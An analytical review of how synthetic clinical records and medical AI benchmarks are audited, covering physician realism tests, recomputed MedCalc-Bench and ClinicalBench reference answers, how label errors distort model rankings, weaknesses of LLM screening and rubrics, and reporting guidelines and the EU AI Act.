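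To show that generated records are practically indistinguishable from real ones, a team has to decide in advance how far above chance physicians' accuracy can be, then show that the whole confidence interval for that accuracy lies below the limit. With a limit of 55%, the team would need nearly 400 independent judgments, even if the physicians got exactly half of them right.

The 100 judgments in this test aren't independent, because they concern only ten charts. If one synthetic chart had an obvious giveaway, all ten physicians might spot it, and that one chart would add ten correct answers. This doesn't seem to have happened, because a kappa of −0.05 is possible only if, on every chart, at least two physicians disagreed with the majority.

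But the kappa describes only these ten charts. The other 1,263 synthetic patients weren't in the test, and even if none of the five synthetic charts tested had a giveaway, up to 45% of the benchmark's charts could have one. As with the *SimSUM* notes, giving each physician a different set would have tested 50 synthetic charts instead of five with the same 100 readings.

The conversion also limits what the result applies to. Removing differences in layout made sense, but the conversion left out the assessment and plan, where a doctor writes down the likely diagnosis, the reasons for it and the treatment. Without that section, the physicians couldn't compare the reasoning in real and synthetic charts, which is much of what a clinician audit has to check. Park and colleagues conclude that the realism comes from the clinical content and not from imitating one hospital's style, but the test can't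 separate the two because the conversion gave every chart the same format.

### A separate check of the answers

Most of the reference answers in Park and colleagues' benchmark come from a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases and findings. In one task, a model has to summarise a chart for a particular specialist, such as a cardiologist. A kidney finding counts as relevant to the cardiologist if the graph links the patient's kidney disease to their heart failure. Park and colleagues checked the medical knowledge behind the answers in a separate study, which didn't use the charts.

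Before the team built the graph, a physician listed 119 pairs of conditions that it should link, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The finished graph linked 111 of them (93%), but a physician had added 15 of those links because the standard medical vocabularies didn't supply them. These additions probably improved the benchmark, but they aren't evidence about pairs that weren't on the list. The automatic methods found 96 of the 119 pairs (81%), which is a better guide to how complete the rest of the graph is.

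The check also didn't count false links. A graph that linked every disease to every other would contain all 119 pairs. The researchers chose not to loosen their criteria to capture the last eight pairs, because that would have let in many false links, and they left counting them to future work. If the graph wrongly connects a finding to a specialty, a model may mention an irrelevant detail without penalty, or even lose credit for leaving it out.

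A good result in one of these studies isn't evidence for the other, because fluent charts could be based on a faulty graph and a sound graph could still produce unbelievable charts. Neither study had clinicians decide whether a particular patient's record supported its diagnosis. In the closest comparison, seven physicians read the charts of 13 patients and listed the diagnoses. Their lists scored an average of 0.66 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answers, with individual physicians ranging from 0.21 to 0.89. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the physicians or the reference answers were wrong.

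The paper's worked example contains an error that neither study would have found. The patient is a 58-year-old man whose first visit is for a perforated appendix. The profile Kimi 2.5 wrote for him lists a previous appendectomy. That would make sense at his second and third visits, since surgeons would normally have removed the appendix at the first, but the profile applies to all three.

The error seems to have affected a reference answer too. For the scan at the first visit, the reference list of possible diagnoses includes stump appendicitis, a rare inflammation of the part of the appendix left behind after surgery, but not ordinary appendicitis, which the benchmark's diagnosis task counts as correct for the same visit. A physician judging whether the chart was real could easily think it was, because operations also appear in the wrong place in real charts. The 119 pairs wouldn't reveal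 the error either, because the links between diseases can all be right even when one patient's events are in an impossible order.

### When clinicians can tell

Clinicians were much better at telling real cases from synthetic ones in an evaluation of Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of medical visits into chart entries. Shah, Hines and colleagues tested it on 736 real cases and 87 synthetic ones written by OpenAI's o3 in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). While clinicians were writing scoring criteria for the cases, they also guessed whether each was real. They had the full transcript and the patient's medical history, but nobody told them where the case came from.

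| | Clinician guessed real | Clinician guessed synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Real case | 379 | 218 |
| Synthetic case | 15 | 95 |

Clinicians recognised 63.5% of real cases and 86.4% of synthetic ones. The average of these two rates is 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average is more informative than the 67.0% of these 707 judgments that were correct, because most of the cases were real and a clinician who called every case real would have scored 84.4%.

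Shah and colleagues think the gap between the two rates shows that synthetic cases contained more detectable flaws. The gap also reflects how readily the clinicians suspected that a case was synthetic. They called 44% of the cases synthetic, although only 16% were. A more suspicious reviewer will catch more synthetic cases but also mislabel more real ones.

The clinicians' reasons for their guesses are more useful than the percentages. Some reasons concerned style, such as over-polished language and speakers who never interrupted each other, while others concerned content, such as drugs that don't exist and a patient whose age or sex differed between the transcript and the chart. A guess of "synthetic" looks the same in the results in either case, so a team that runs this test should ask for the reason and send any content errors to the audit.

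In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), two neurologists read the same 60 letters and classed each as written by a doctor, synthetic but doctor-like, or synthetic and not doctor-like. Both recognised every real letter. They mistook only 3.3% and 23.3% of the synthetic letters for a doctor's, yet described the synthetic letters as clinically coherent. The middle category is useful because it lets a reviewer recognise a letter as synthetic without calling it a bad imitation. One neurologist judged 86.7% of the synthetic letters at least doctor-like and the other 56.7%.

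A score below chance also needs careful interpretation. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, found that participants correctly classified replies from GPT-4o's simulated patients less than half the time. People who can't tell the difference should be right about half the time overall. A lower rate on the synthetic replies may mean that participants tended to answer "real" regardless of the reply, or that they noticed a difference but misread it, for instance by taking fluent speech as a sign of a real patient. The rate for real replies helps distinguish these explanations.

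Shah and colleagues argue that synthetic cases don't have to pass for real, as long as they help developers improve the system. An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that realistic wording matters more for a benchmark about searching charts than for one about diagnosis. They had GPT 5.3 rewrite the notes of 100 *Synthetic Hospital* patients without changing the facts, then tested four models on both versions. Diagnosis scores changed by at most 0.025, while scores for finding the relevant parts of a chart fell for all four models, by 0.058 to 0.144. Both versions were synthetic, so the experiment can't show how the models would score on real notes.

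### Correct but unconvincing, convincing but wrong

Earlier language models often wrote notes that had the facts right but didn't read like a doctor's. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?* (2024), Falis, Gema and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists of real patients' diagnoses and procedures and had it write the summaries. Four clinicians scored ten of these summaries and ten real ones on a scale of 1 to 5.

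| Average score | Real | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, rare conditions | 4.35 | 4.53 |
| Correctness, other conditions | 4.18 | 4.38 |
| Could such a patient exist? | 4.75 | 3.15 |
| Is the hospital course plausible? | 4.78 | 2.25 |
| Acceptable for clinical use | 4.55 | 2.23 |

GPT-3.5's small lead on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the clinicians scored how accurately each summary described the patient's conditions and procedures, and the model tended to copy every item on its list, down to "anaemia, which was unspecified". The score therefore measured something close to faithfulness to the source. The clinicians commented that the model's summaries gave impacted ear wax the same weight as critical illnesses and presented complications of diabetes as unrelated facts. They also said they could tell which summaries were real, although the researchers had hidden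 this from them.

The lead on correctness could be chance, because there were so few summaries and agreement between the clinicians was poor, but the 2.5-point gap in plausibility is hard to dismiss. Newer models write more convincingly, so the greater worry now is records that are plausible but wrong, as in the mental health records that Sharoff and colleagues studied.

Reviewers may find little in a record that shows whether it is real. In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing* (2019), Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on data from SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure treatment, to generate synthetic participants. Three physicians rated 50 real and 50 synthetic participants for realism on a ten-point scale. The real participants averaged 5.26 and the synthetic ones 5.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance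 (p = 0.333).

The physicians saw only graphs of blood pressure and the number of drugs over 12 visits, not written records. Even the real participants scored near the middle of the scale, and the physicians said they seldom felt sure enough to give an extreme score. The similar averages may therefore mean either that the imitation was good or that the graphs contained too little information to judge. A language model's note gives a reviewer far more to examine, so this result can't support claims about synthetic notes.

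Teaching cases offer some evidence that a convincing story can hide mistakes. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*. In one study, students' satisfaction with generated cases didn't match experts' ratings of accuracy and safety. Zouakia and colleagues suggest from this that realistic narratives may obscure inaccuracies. Their suggestion is cautious and rests on a single study, and satisfaction isn't quite the same as finding a case realistic. Students also know less medicine than the clinicians who audit benchmarks, so the finding may not apply to those clinicians.

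Five of the studies reported that people had difficulty telling generated material from human work, while others found contradictory histories, unsuitable tests and wrong treatments in it. Yet only 38 of the 62 studies that evaluated their material had experts check its clinical accuracy.

### Records that are too tidy

A record can also be correct and look realistic but test the wrong skill. Real charts have gaps and contradictions. In a real version of the pneumonia case, the emergency note might list "no known allergies" while a clinic letter from 2015 describes the anaphylaxis. A doctor has to find the letter, notice the conflict and decide which entry to believe. The synthetic record puts the reaction in the allergy section, so a model that reads only that section will get the case right but could still harm a real patient. A clinician auditing the synthetic record would find nothing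 wrong with its allergy section.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that *Synthetic Hospital* doesn't deliberately simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors. The exam questions it draws on make its charts even tidier, because people who write such questions choose findings that lead to one answer. The physicians in the guess test might not notice this, since some real charts also contain no contradictions. The problem becomes visible only when you compare the charts and find that none of them contains any.

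It is also easy to add the wrong kind of messiness to a record, or to remove it from the wrong place. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of Synthea records for software that finds patients overdue for tests or preventive care. The researchers judged the records unrealistically sparse and repetitive, revised them, and compared both versions with totals from real patients.

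| | Original | Revised | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 79% | 72% | 67% |
| Patients without a single usable measure | 39% | 3% | 30% |
| Descriptions that begin with one of the three commonest opening words | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The revision brought the amount of missing data closer to reality, but it almost eliminated patients with no usable data, who make up 30% of the real group. It also varied the wording of descriptions, although those in the real data are just as repetitive as the ones it replaced. The researchers' summary measure of distance from the real patients rose from 9.7 to 30.7. Bazgir and colleagues reasonably treat improving a benchmark's internal structure and matching a real population as separate aims. But software that does well on the revised records has been tested on few patients about whom almost nothing is known.

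In other fields, the synthetic records had too little missing data. Race was unknown for 64.7% of the real patients and language for 63.5%, while the benchmark had far fewer such gaps. The team's existing automatic checks detected none of these problems. Even a version that the researchers had deliberately made unrealistic scored 0.917, above the pass mark of 0.90.

A team that wants its records to have realistic flaws should therefore first measure, in real charts, how often each field is empty, how often two notes conflict, and what they conflict about. It can then add gaps and conflicts to records that clinicians have already approved. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* mentions adding noise to existing text as one possible use of its software.

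A clinician needs to recheck the case after each change, because removing a test result can leave it without one clear right answer. The reviewers also need a list of the deliberate changes, or they will report them as errors. If the team keeps the original and changed versions of each case, it can test a model on both and compare the scores to measure how much the model depends on tidy records.

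## Audits that found wrong reference answers

Even a record with all the gaps and contradictions of a real chart makes a bad test if the reference answer is wrong. Audits suggest that roughly a quarter of the answers are wrong in MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical risk scores. In ClinicalBench, a set of questions about hospital charts, more than half are wrong. Both figures are far above the 2.9% that physicians confirmed in MedQA. Software produced most of the answers in MedCalc-Bench and ClinicalBench.

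### The review that MedCalc-Bench had passed

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the 1,047 test cases in *MedCalc-Bench* as manually reviewed. Each case pairs a patient note with a question about one of 55 scores or values, such as pneumonia severity or estimated kidney function. Medical professionals checked and corrected the values that GPT-4 had extracted from the notes, and a program then calculated the answers. According to the appendix, these professionals were co-authors of the paper.

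The review therefore covered only the middle of the process. The paper doesn't describe anyone checking whether the score that GPT-3.5 had picked suited the patient, or working out an answer by hand to compare it with the program's. (It does say that human experts verified the explanations, but not how.)

The reviewers had a lot to correct in the models' output. A sample from the first extraction step lists the patient's bilirubin as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of the gallbladder wall, while the note gives a bilirubin of 7.93 mg/dL. The same sample lists a systolic blood pressure of 110, but the note mentions no blood pressure, and 110 was the patient's pulse.

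The team found no usable notes for 21 of the 55 scores, so it used 420 invented notes for them, which make up about 40% of the test set. Clinicians wrote 220 of these notes, and the team generated the other 200 from templates. There is little to misread in a template note because the team puts in the values itself, but the program that calculates the answer can still be wrong.

### Recomputing the answers

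Ye and colleagues audited the test set in three stages, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first two. In the first, they gave the model the note, the question, the old answer, the values GPT-4 had extracted and a description of the calculation. They let it search the web and told it to flag only clinically important problems. They ran it five times on each case and counted the case as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. This identified 279 likely errors (26.6% of cases) across 40 of the 55 scores.

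A physician on the team read seven of the flagged cases together with the model's criticism and agreed with it every time. This is weak support for the flags, because up to 35% of them could still be false alarms even if the seven had been a random sample, and reading the criticism first may have swayed the physician's judgment.

In the second stage, new runs of the model received only the note and the question. They could search the web, run code and answer that the score couldn't be computed. At least four of five runs had to agree, with some allowance for near misses. This settled 887 cases and left 160 unsettled. In 220 of the 887, the new answer differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs concluded that there was no answer. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. The two stages produced similar percentages, but both used the same model, so any consistent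 misreading could affect both.

The errors were of three kinds:

- GPT-4 had extracted a wrong value. In one case it seems to have taken the haemoglobin for the albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible level.
- The program's scoring rule was wrong. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, it counted one component twice.
- The question had no answer. One case applied a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

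Ye and colleagues suggest keeping cases of the third kind and making "cannot be computed" the reference answer, to test whether a model declines to calculate an answer when it should.

In the third stage, three physicians recomputed the scores for 50 of the 286 cases, drawn from a list ranked by how much the old and new answers differed. They saw only the note and the question, and mostly worked out the score from scratch. The new answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases (74%; 95% interval, 60% to 84%), and the old answers matched in 10 (20%; 11% to 33%). Neither answer matched in at least 3 cases.

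Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the old answers are likely wrong or impossible to compute. They counted all 160 unsettled cases as sound, which makes the figure too low. But they also counted every disagreement as a mistake in the old answer, and the physicians matched the old answer in a fifth of the cases they checked. If the same held for all 286 cases counted as wrong or impossible to compute, about 229 old answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set, before counting any errors in the other 761 cases. The physicians' sample favoured the largest disagreements, so the share could be lower still, and the 20% match rate doesn't measure the old answers' accuracy across the benchmark.

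Only one physician recomputed each case, so the audit can't show how often two would have agreed. The physicians' comments suggest they would sometimes have disagreed. Many notes cover weeks or months of illness, and the question doesn't specify which day's values to use. Rules also differ between guidelines. Under older American guidance, 80 mg of methadone a day converts to 960 mg of morphine, while the current conversion gives 376 mg.

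All three physicians also co-wrote the audit. Blinding limited any bias this could have caused, since they couldn't easily favour an answer without seeing either one.

A different procedure found far fewer faults in the same test set. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, reviewed the cases by hand and asked a board-certified clinician to recheck every questionable one. They removed 108 cases, about 10%. The clinician saw only the cases that the first reviewers had doubted, and reviewers may have missed further errors by anchoring on the existing answers.

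### Effects on scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested several leading models on the 887 cases that had a new answer. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when marked against the old answers, and the same responses scored 16 to 23 points higher when marked against the new ones.

Part of that gain may come from models agreeing with one another. Physicians supplied the answers to 50 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied nearly all the rest. If another model misreads a note in the same way as Gemini, its mistake will match the new answer and be scored as correct.

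Training a model on wrong answers can also do harm. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases, one with the old answers and the other with Gemini's new ones. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever its response matches the reference. On the 50 cases that physicians had recomputed, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy with the new answers averaged 51.9% and the other averaged 38.4%.

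The published interval for that difference, 10.6 to 16.6 points, doesn't seem to account for the small number of cases. With 50 cases, a single score of 52% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. The interval probably reflects only how much the scores varied between saved versions of the two models. The 50 cases also came from those where the two sets of answers differed, which makes the effect look larger. The gap was 8.7 points over all 887 cases, measured against the new answers, and about one point on three other medical test sets.

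### Errors in the calculator code

The 2024 review checked the values entered into the program. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the program's code for all 55 scores against clinical publications, guidelines and the website the scores came from. The audit reports more than 20 errors. The published table includes nine wrong formulas or rules, five programming faults, three wrong thresholds and three rounding errors.

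Some of the errors are spelling mistakes in the code. The Charlson Comorbidity Index adds up points for chronic illnesses, but the code that calculates it contains the name "liver_diease", so patients with liver disease get no points for it. Checking the extracted values would not have revealed this, because a reviewer would have correctly confirmed that the patient had liver disease.

MedCalc-Bench still had faults after it was corrected. Its developers have released several revised versions since November 2025, including MedCalc-Bench Verified. Krohn-Grimberghe tested two models on that version, with the scoring rules included in the prompt. GLM-4.6V failed 198 cases, and GPT-5.2 then failed 58 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the 58 failures to the benchmark, 29 to the model and ten to ambiguity. Ten of the 19 benchmark failures came from one mismatched name in the code for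 APACHE II, an intensive care score.

These figures need checking too. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone with the help of language models, and sorted the 58 failures partly by GPT-5.2's assessment of its own mistakes. At least one of the corrections to the code looks wrong. CURB-65, the pneumonia score that couldn't be calculated for the invented case without a blood urea value, gives a point for urea above 7 mmol/L, equivalent to a urea nitrogen of 19.6 mg/dL in American units. The original code gave the point above 19 mg/dL and the corrected code gives it above 20, so a patient with exactly 20 meets the published definition but no longer gets the point.

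*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), by other researchers, cites the audits as a reason for using a corrected release as its main benchmark.

### ClinicalBench

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) reports an even higher share of wrong reference answers in a benchmark that Stinard had built. Its 400 questions about 43 real hospital patients test whether a model can separate a patient's current conditions from ones that the notes rule out, that a relative had or that are in the past. Software that labels medical statements produced the reference answers, and physicians had made 54 corrections.

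Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 questions and found 56% of the reference answers defective. Two outside physicians reviewed 100 answers and found 61% to 64% of them defective. The main cause was that the software systematically misread "history of" heart failure to mean that the heart failure had resolved, when doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic condition. The public test set still contains the defective answers because Stinard reserved the corrections for a later version.

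The audit also undermined the paper's main result. Stinard built the benchmark to test EpiKG, a system that finds the relevant facts in a patient's chart and passes them to a language model. Stinard first measured EpiKG's benefit by searching the model's responses for keywords expected from the reference answers. By this measure, EpiKG raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 39.5 points over 362 questions. But most of the reference answers were wrong, and the keyword search agreed with Stinard's own verdicts on the responses only 54% of the time.

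An external reviewer then objected that one person had designed the benchmark, built the system and judged the answers. In response, Stinard made a different comparison the main result. The two outside physicians rated two answers to each of 50 questions, one from the model alone and one from the model with EpiKG, without knowing which was which. An answer counted as correct only if both physicians accepted it. The model got 12 right alone and 23 with EpiKG, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% interval, 5 to 32). Stinard acknowledges having calculated this result before making it the main one.

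Leaving out the author's ratings made the result more credible, but it still depends heavily on one person.

| Rater | Accepted without EpiKG | Accepted with EpiKG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 14 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 36 points |
| Senior outside physician | 12 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 30 points |
| Outside resident | 32 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 2 points |
| Both outside physicians | 12 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 22 points |

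Both outsiders had to accept an answer, so the stricter one, the senior physician, largely decided the outcome. The resident accepted all 12 of the answers the senior physician accepted in the first column and 23 of the 27 in the second. The resident, who was the only rater with no earlier connection to Stinard, saw almost no benefit from EpiKG. But with only 50 questions, the resident's ratings are also compatible with a gain of up to about 22 points.

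### How wrong answers change a ranking

The effect of wrong reference answers on a score depends on how often a model gives the same wrong answer. Let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong, *a* the model's accuracy on the soundly labelled cases, and *m* how often it gives the wrong reference answer on the others. Then:

measured score = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong.

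| | a | m | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 83.3% |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 85.2% |

Model B ranks first because it matches more of the benchmark's wrong labels. It is right on at most 40% of the wrongly labelled cases, so its true accuracy is at most 83.2%. If model A is as accurate on those cases as on the rest, its true accuracy is 92%.

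The ranking of these two models reverses once more than 6.8% of the reference answers are wrong. In the 1,000-case example, one reviewer's audit left 4.5% of cases faulty. If those faults were all in the reference answers, model A's lead would shrink from 4 points to 1.3.

If no model gives the wrong reference answers, *m* is zero for all of them, so every score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. Random errors in a benchmark are therefore less likely to change the ranking than errors that some models share.

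Under the formula, a model that is always right scores 1 − e, so a model that scores higher must have matched some wrong answers. If 27.3% of MedCalc-Bench's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 72.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe lists a published score of 73.95% on the original test set, from a model trained on the benchmark's training cases. The same program calculated the answers for the training and test cases, so the model could have learned the program's mistakes. If only 22% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 78%, and a model could score 73.95% without matching any wrong answers.

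A model related to the generator may have a high *m* for similar reasons. Suppose a language model has learned from old textbooks that a certain drug is the first choice, and writes that drug into the reference answers. A later version that learned from the same textbooks will tend to choose it too, as will a smaller model trained on the first one's output. Related models may also resolve an ambiguous question in the same way, such as by using the values from the first visit when the note describes three visits. An unrelated model's mistakes are less likely to match those in the reference answers.

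A team can measure *m* directly by having physicians correct some of the reference answers, then counting how often each tested model gives the original answers to those questions. It should do the same for the model that helped with the corrections. Any mistakes left in Gemini's new answers to MedCalc-Bench would favour models that resemble Gemini.

A model's accuracy on wrongly labelled cases can also differ from *a*. On ClinicalBench, the model was right on 46% of cases with a correct reference answer and 59% of cases with a wrong one, so *m* was at most 41%. Because 56% of the reference answers were wrong, exact marking would have given the model a score of at most 43%, although it was right about 53% of the time.

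### Letting models choose what clinicians see

Ye and colleagues had the models read all 1,047 cases and gave the physicians only 50, which put the physicians' time where errors were most likely. But the physicians read none of the 601 cases where Gemini's answer agreed with the old one. If Gemini and GPT-4 misread the same note in the same way, the physicians would not have seen the error. The audit also sets no upper limit on the number of wrong answers among these 601 cases, because the physicians did not check a random sample of them. If they had recomputed 50 chosen at random and agreed with the answer every time, the limit would have been about 35.

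Language models are especially poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact in each of a set of medical consultation notes. Language models then scored the changed and unchanged notes against the transcript. Across eight ways of instructing the models, the changed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

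A screening model has no unchanged note for comparison, which makes its task harder. When the models were given one note at a time, none of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs changed how many notes the models flagged, but the flags still didn't usefully separate faulty notes from the rest.

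Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text in the note. They got better results when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that checked the facts separately flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes.

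The next table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, of which 100 have an omission and the rest are sound.

| Screening method | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Faulty cases that clinicians never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 25 | 24 | 75 |
| Single prompt | 37 | 56 | 63 |

Even with the better method, clinicians don't get to see most of the omissions, which they might have noticed. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. For a synthetic record without a source, the team would also have to supply the list of facts, for example from a guideline on what such a record should contain.

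Clinicians' own notes also need checking before they are used as reference answers. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations, and all 98 had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, although some omissions may be reasonable because a good note can be shorter than the conversation.

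Rubrics, the fixed lists of criteria that benchmarks such as HealthBench use to score long answers, can miss medical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert a single medical error into each, and scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks they tested, the two versions most often received the same score. HealthBench did best, with 0.599 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

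Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, read 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They largely agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could do so, but these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. For example, an answer that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose still meets a criterion that covers only the choice of drug.

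Farrow and colleagues improved detection by naming the type of error in the rubric. With a criterion about fabricated evidence, the grading model flagged 90.6% of invented studies and guidelines, but it also flagged real studies, particularly those published after its training data ended. A team can add such criteria only for errors it has thought of, and the same applies to the instructions for a screening model.

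Searching for evidence depends less on anticipating errors. Farrow and colleagues had a model split answers into claims and look each one up on the web. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, excluding omissions, the model flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, because nobody had verified the originals. Used as a screen, the method would send clinicians more than half of the answers that had no inserted error, which would save them little time.

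A team that screens with a model can reduce these risks by choosing one from a different developer than the generator's and by hiding its verdicts from the clinicians. It should also add any seeded errors before the screening, or the measured detection rate will cover only the clinicians' review. The audit's overall detection rate is the screen's rate multiplied by the clinicians' rate. If the screen flags 37% of the cases with an omission and the clinicians recognise 60% of the ones they receive, the audit catches 22%.

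## What an audit report should contain

An audit report should give both the screen's detection rate and the clinicians' detection rate so that readers can multiply them. It should also include enough detail for readers to calculate agreement between reviewers, put an upper limit on the fault rate and see whether an author cast the deciding vote. Four guidelines and one law cover some of this information, but none sets a pass mark, a number of reviewers or a sample size for synthetic records.

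### What the guidelines cover

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 items for studies that develop or test medical language models. Authors who follow it report the number of annotators, their background and instructions, the share of the data that more than one annotator labelled, and how well the annotators agreed. The checklist has no item on what the researchers hid from the annotators.

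*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents the CHART guideline, whose item on blinding covers only whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. Under CHART, authors also report the number and characteristics of the evaluators and how they chose the sample size. CHART applies to studies in which researchers question a chatbot about health and judge its replies, so an audit of patient records falls outside its scope.

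The closest match to a reporting standard for these audits is GRRAS, a 15-item guideline from 2011 for studies of reliability and agreement. Authors who follow it explain how they chose the number of raters and cases, how they selected the cases, what information the raters had, and whether the raters worked independently. They also report the uncertainty of any agreement figure and, if possible, publish detailed results online.

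In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) used GRRAS to describe how they built a set of biopsies for testing pathologists. Three experts, working independently and blinded, each recorded a diagnosis on a standard form before discussing any disagreement at a shared microscope. The paper also gives the reasons 48 biopsies were ineligible. Oster and colleagues recommend adding an item to GRRAS on how researchers define the reference diagnosis, and an audit of reference answers would need that item.

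QUEST is the only one of the four guidelines that suggests numbers. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, based it on 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. They recommend at least 130 outputs for uses such as clinical decision support and 100 for others, with six evaluators for clinical uses and four for education and research. (One of their worked examples gives the clinical minimum as seven.)

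The sample sizes come from the 75th percentile of earlier studies. They are large for the field, where the median study of decision support had 22 outputs and two evaluators, but they aren't based on a calculation of how many outputs a team needs to review to find faults. If a team reviewed 130 synthetic records and found no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate would be 2.3%, or 230 faulty records in 10,000. That may be good enough for some benchmarks but not for others.

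QUEST also has evaluators discuss their disagreements, revise the instructions and repeat the evaluation until they reach consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7. This target doesn't suit an audit in which most records pass. If two reviewers each pass 95 of 100 records, their kappa reaches 0.7 only if they disagree on no more than two records. A team that must repeat the evaluation until it reaches the target may train its reviewers to agree instead of to find faults.

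A team can follow a reporting guideline and still do a poor audit. Huo and colleagues say that CHART isn't a tool for judging quality, and *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a 2026 review protocol, had to adapt GRRAS to use it that way.

Many authors don't follow reporting guidelines. Only one of eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review, cited a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of their data and seldom shared code. Some of those authors probably couldn't have used TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared only in January 2025.

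### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. It doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or require clinicians to check the data. It also doesn't apply to researchers who publish a benchmark.

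These rules apply to a benchmark only if a provider uses it as testing data for a high-risk system. The provider would then need evidence that the reference answers are sound, and a detailed audit report could supply some of it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

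The rules for medical devices may change again. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a December 2025 proposal to move these devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products. The 2026 amendment made the same move for machinery. This took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write the equivalent requirements into machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

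### Lost evidence in Doctorina MedBench

In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) tested a program called AI Doctor against GPT-5 on 254 invented cases. Physicians wrote the cases, and a language model played the patients. All the authors work for the company that makes AI Doctor.

At least two of the team's own physicians reviewed each case, without blinding. The team didn't keep all the verdicts from before the physicians reached consensus, so it couldn't calculate how well they had agreed. The final set doesn't show how often they initially disagreed.

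The team also lost the version identifier, the date it froze the cases, and the file's hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone edits them), so nobody can now confirm that the published cases are exactly the ones the physicians approved.

Kozlova and colleagues acknowledge these losses and list what a future release should keep, including full dialogues, model versions and scores. But the list doesn't include the physicians' individual verdicts on the cases, so a team could follow it and still be unable to calculate agreement.

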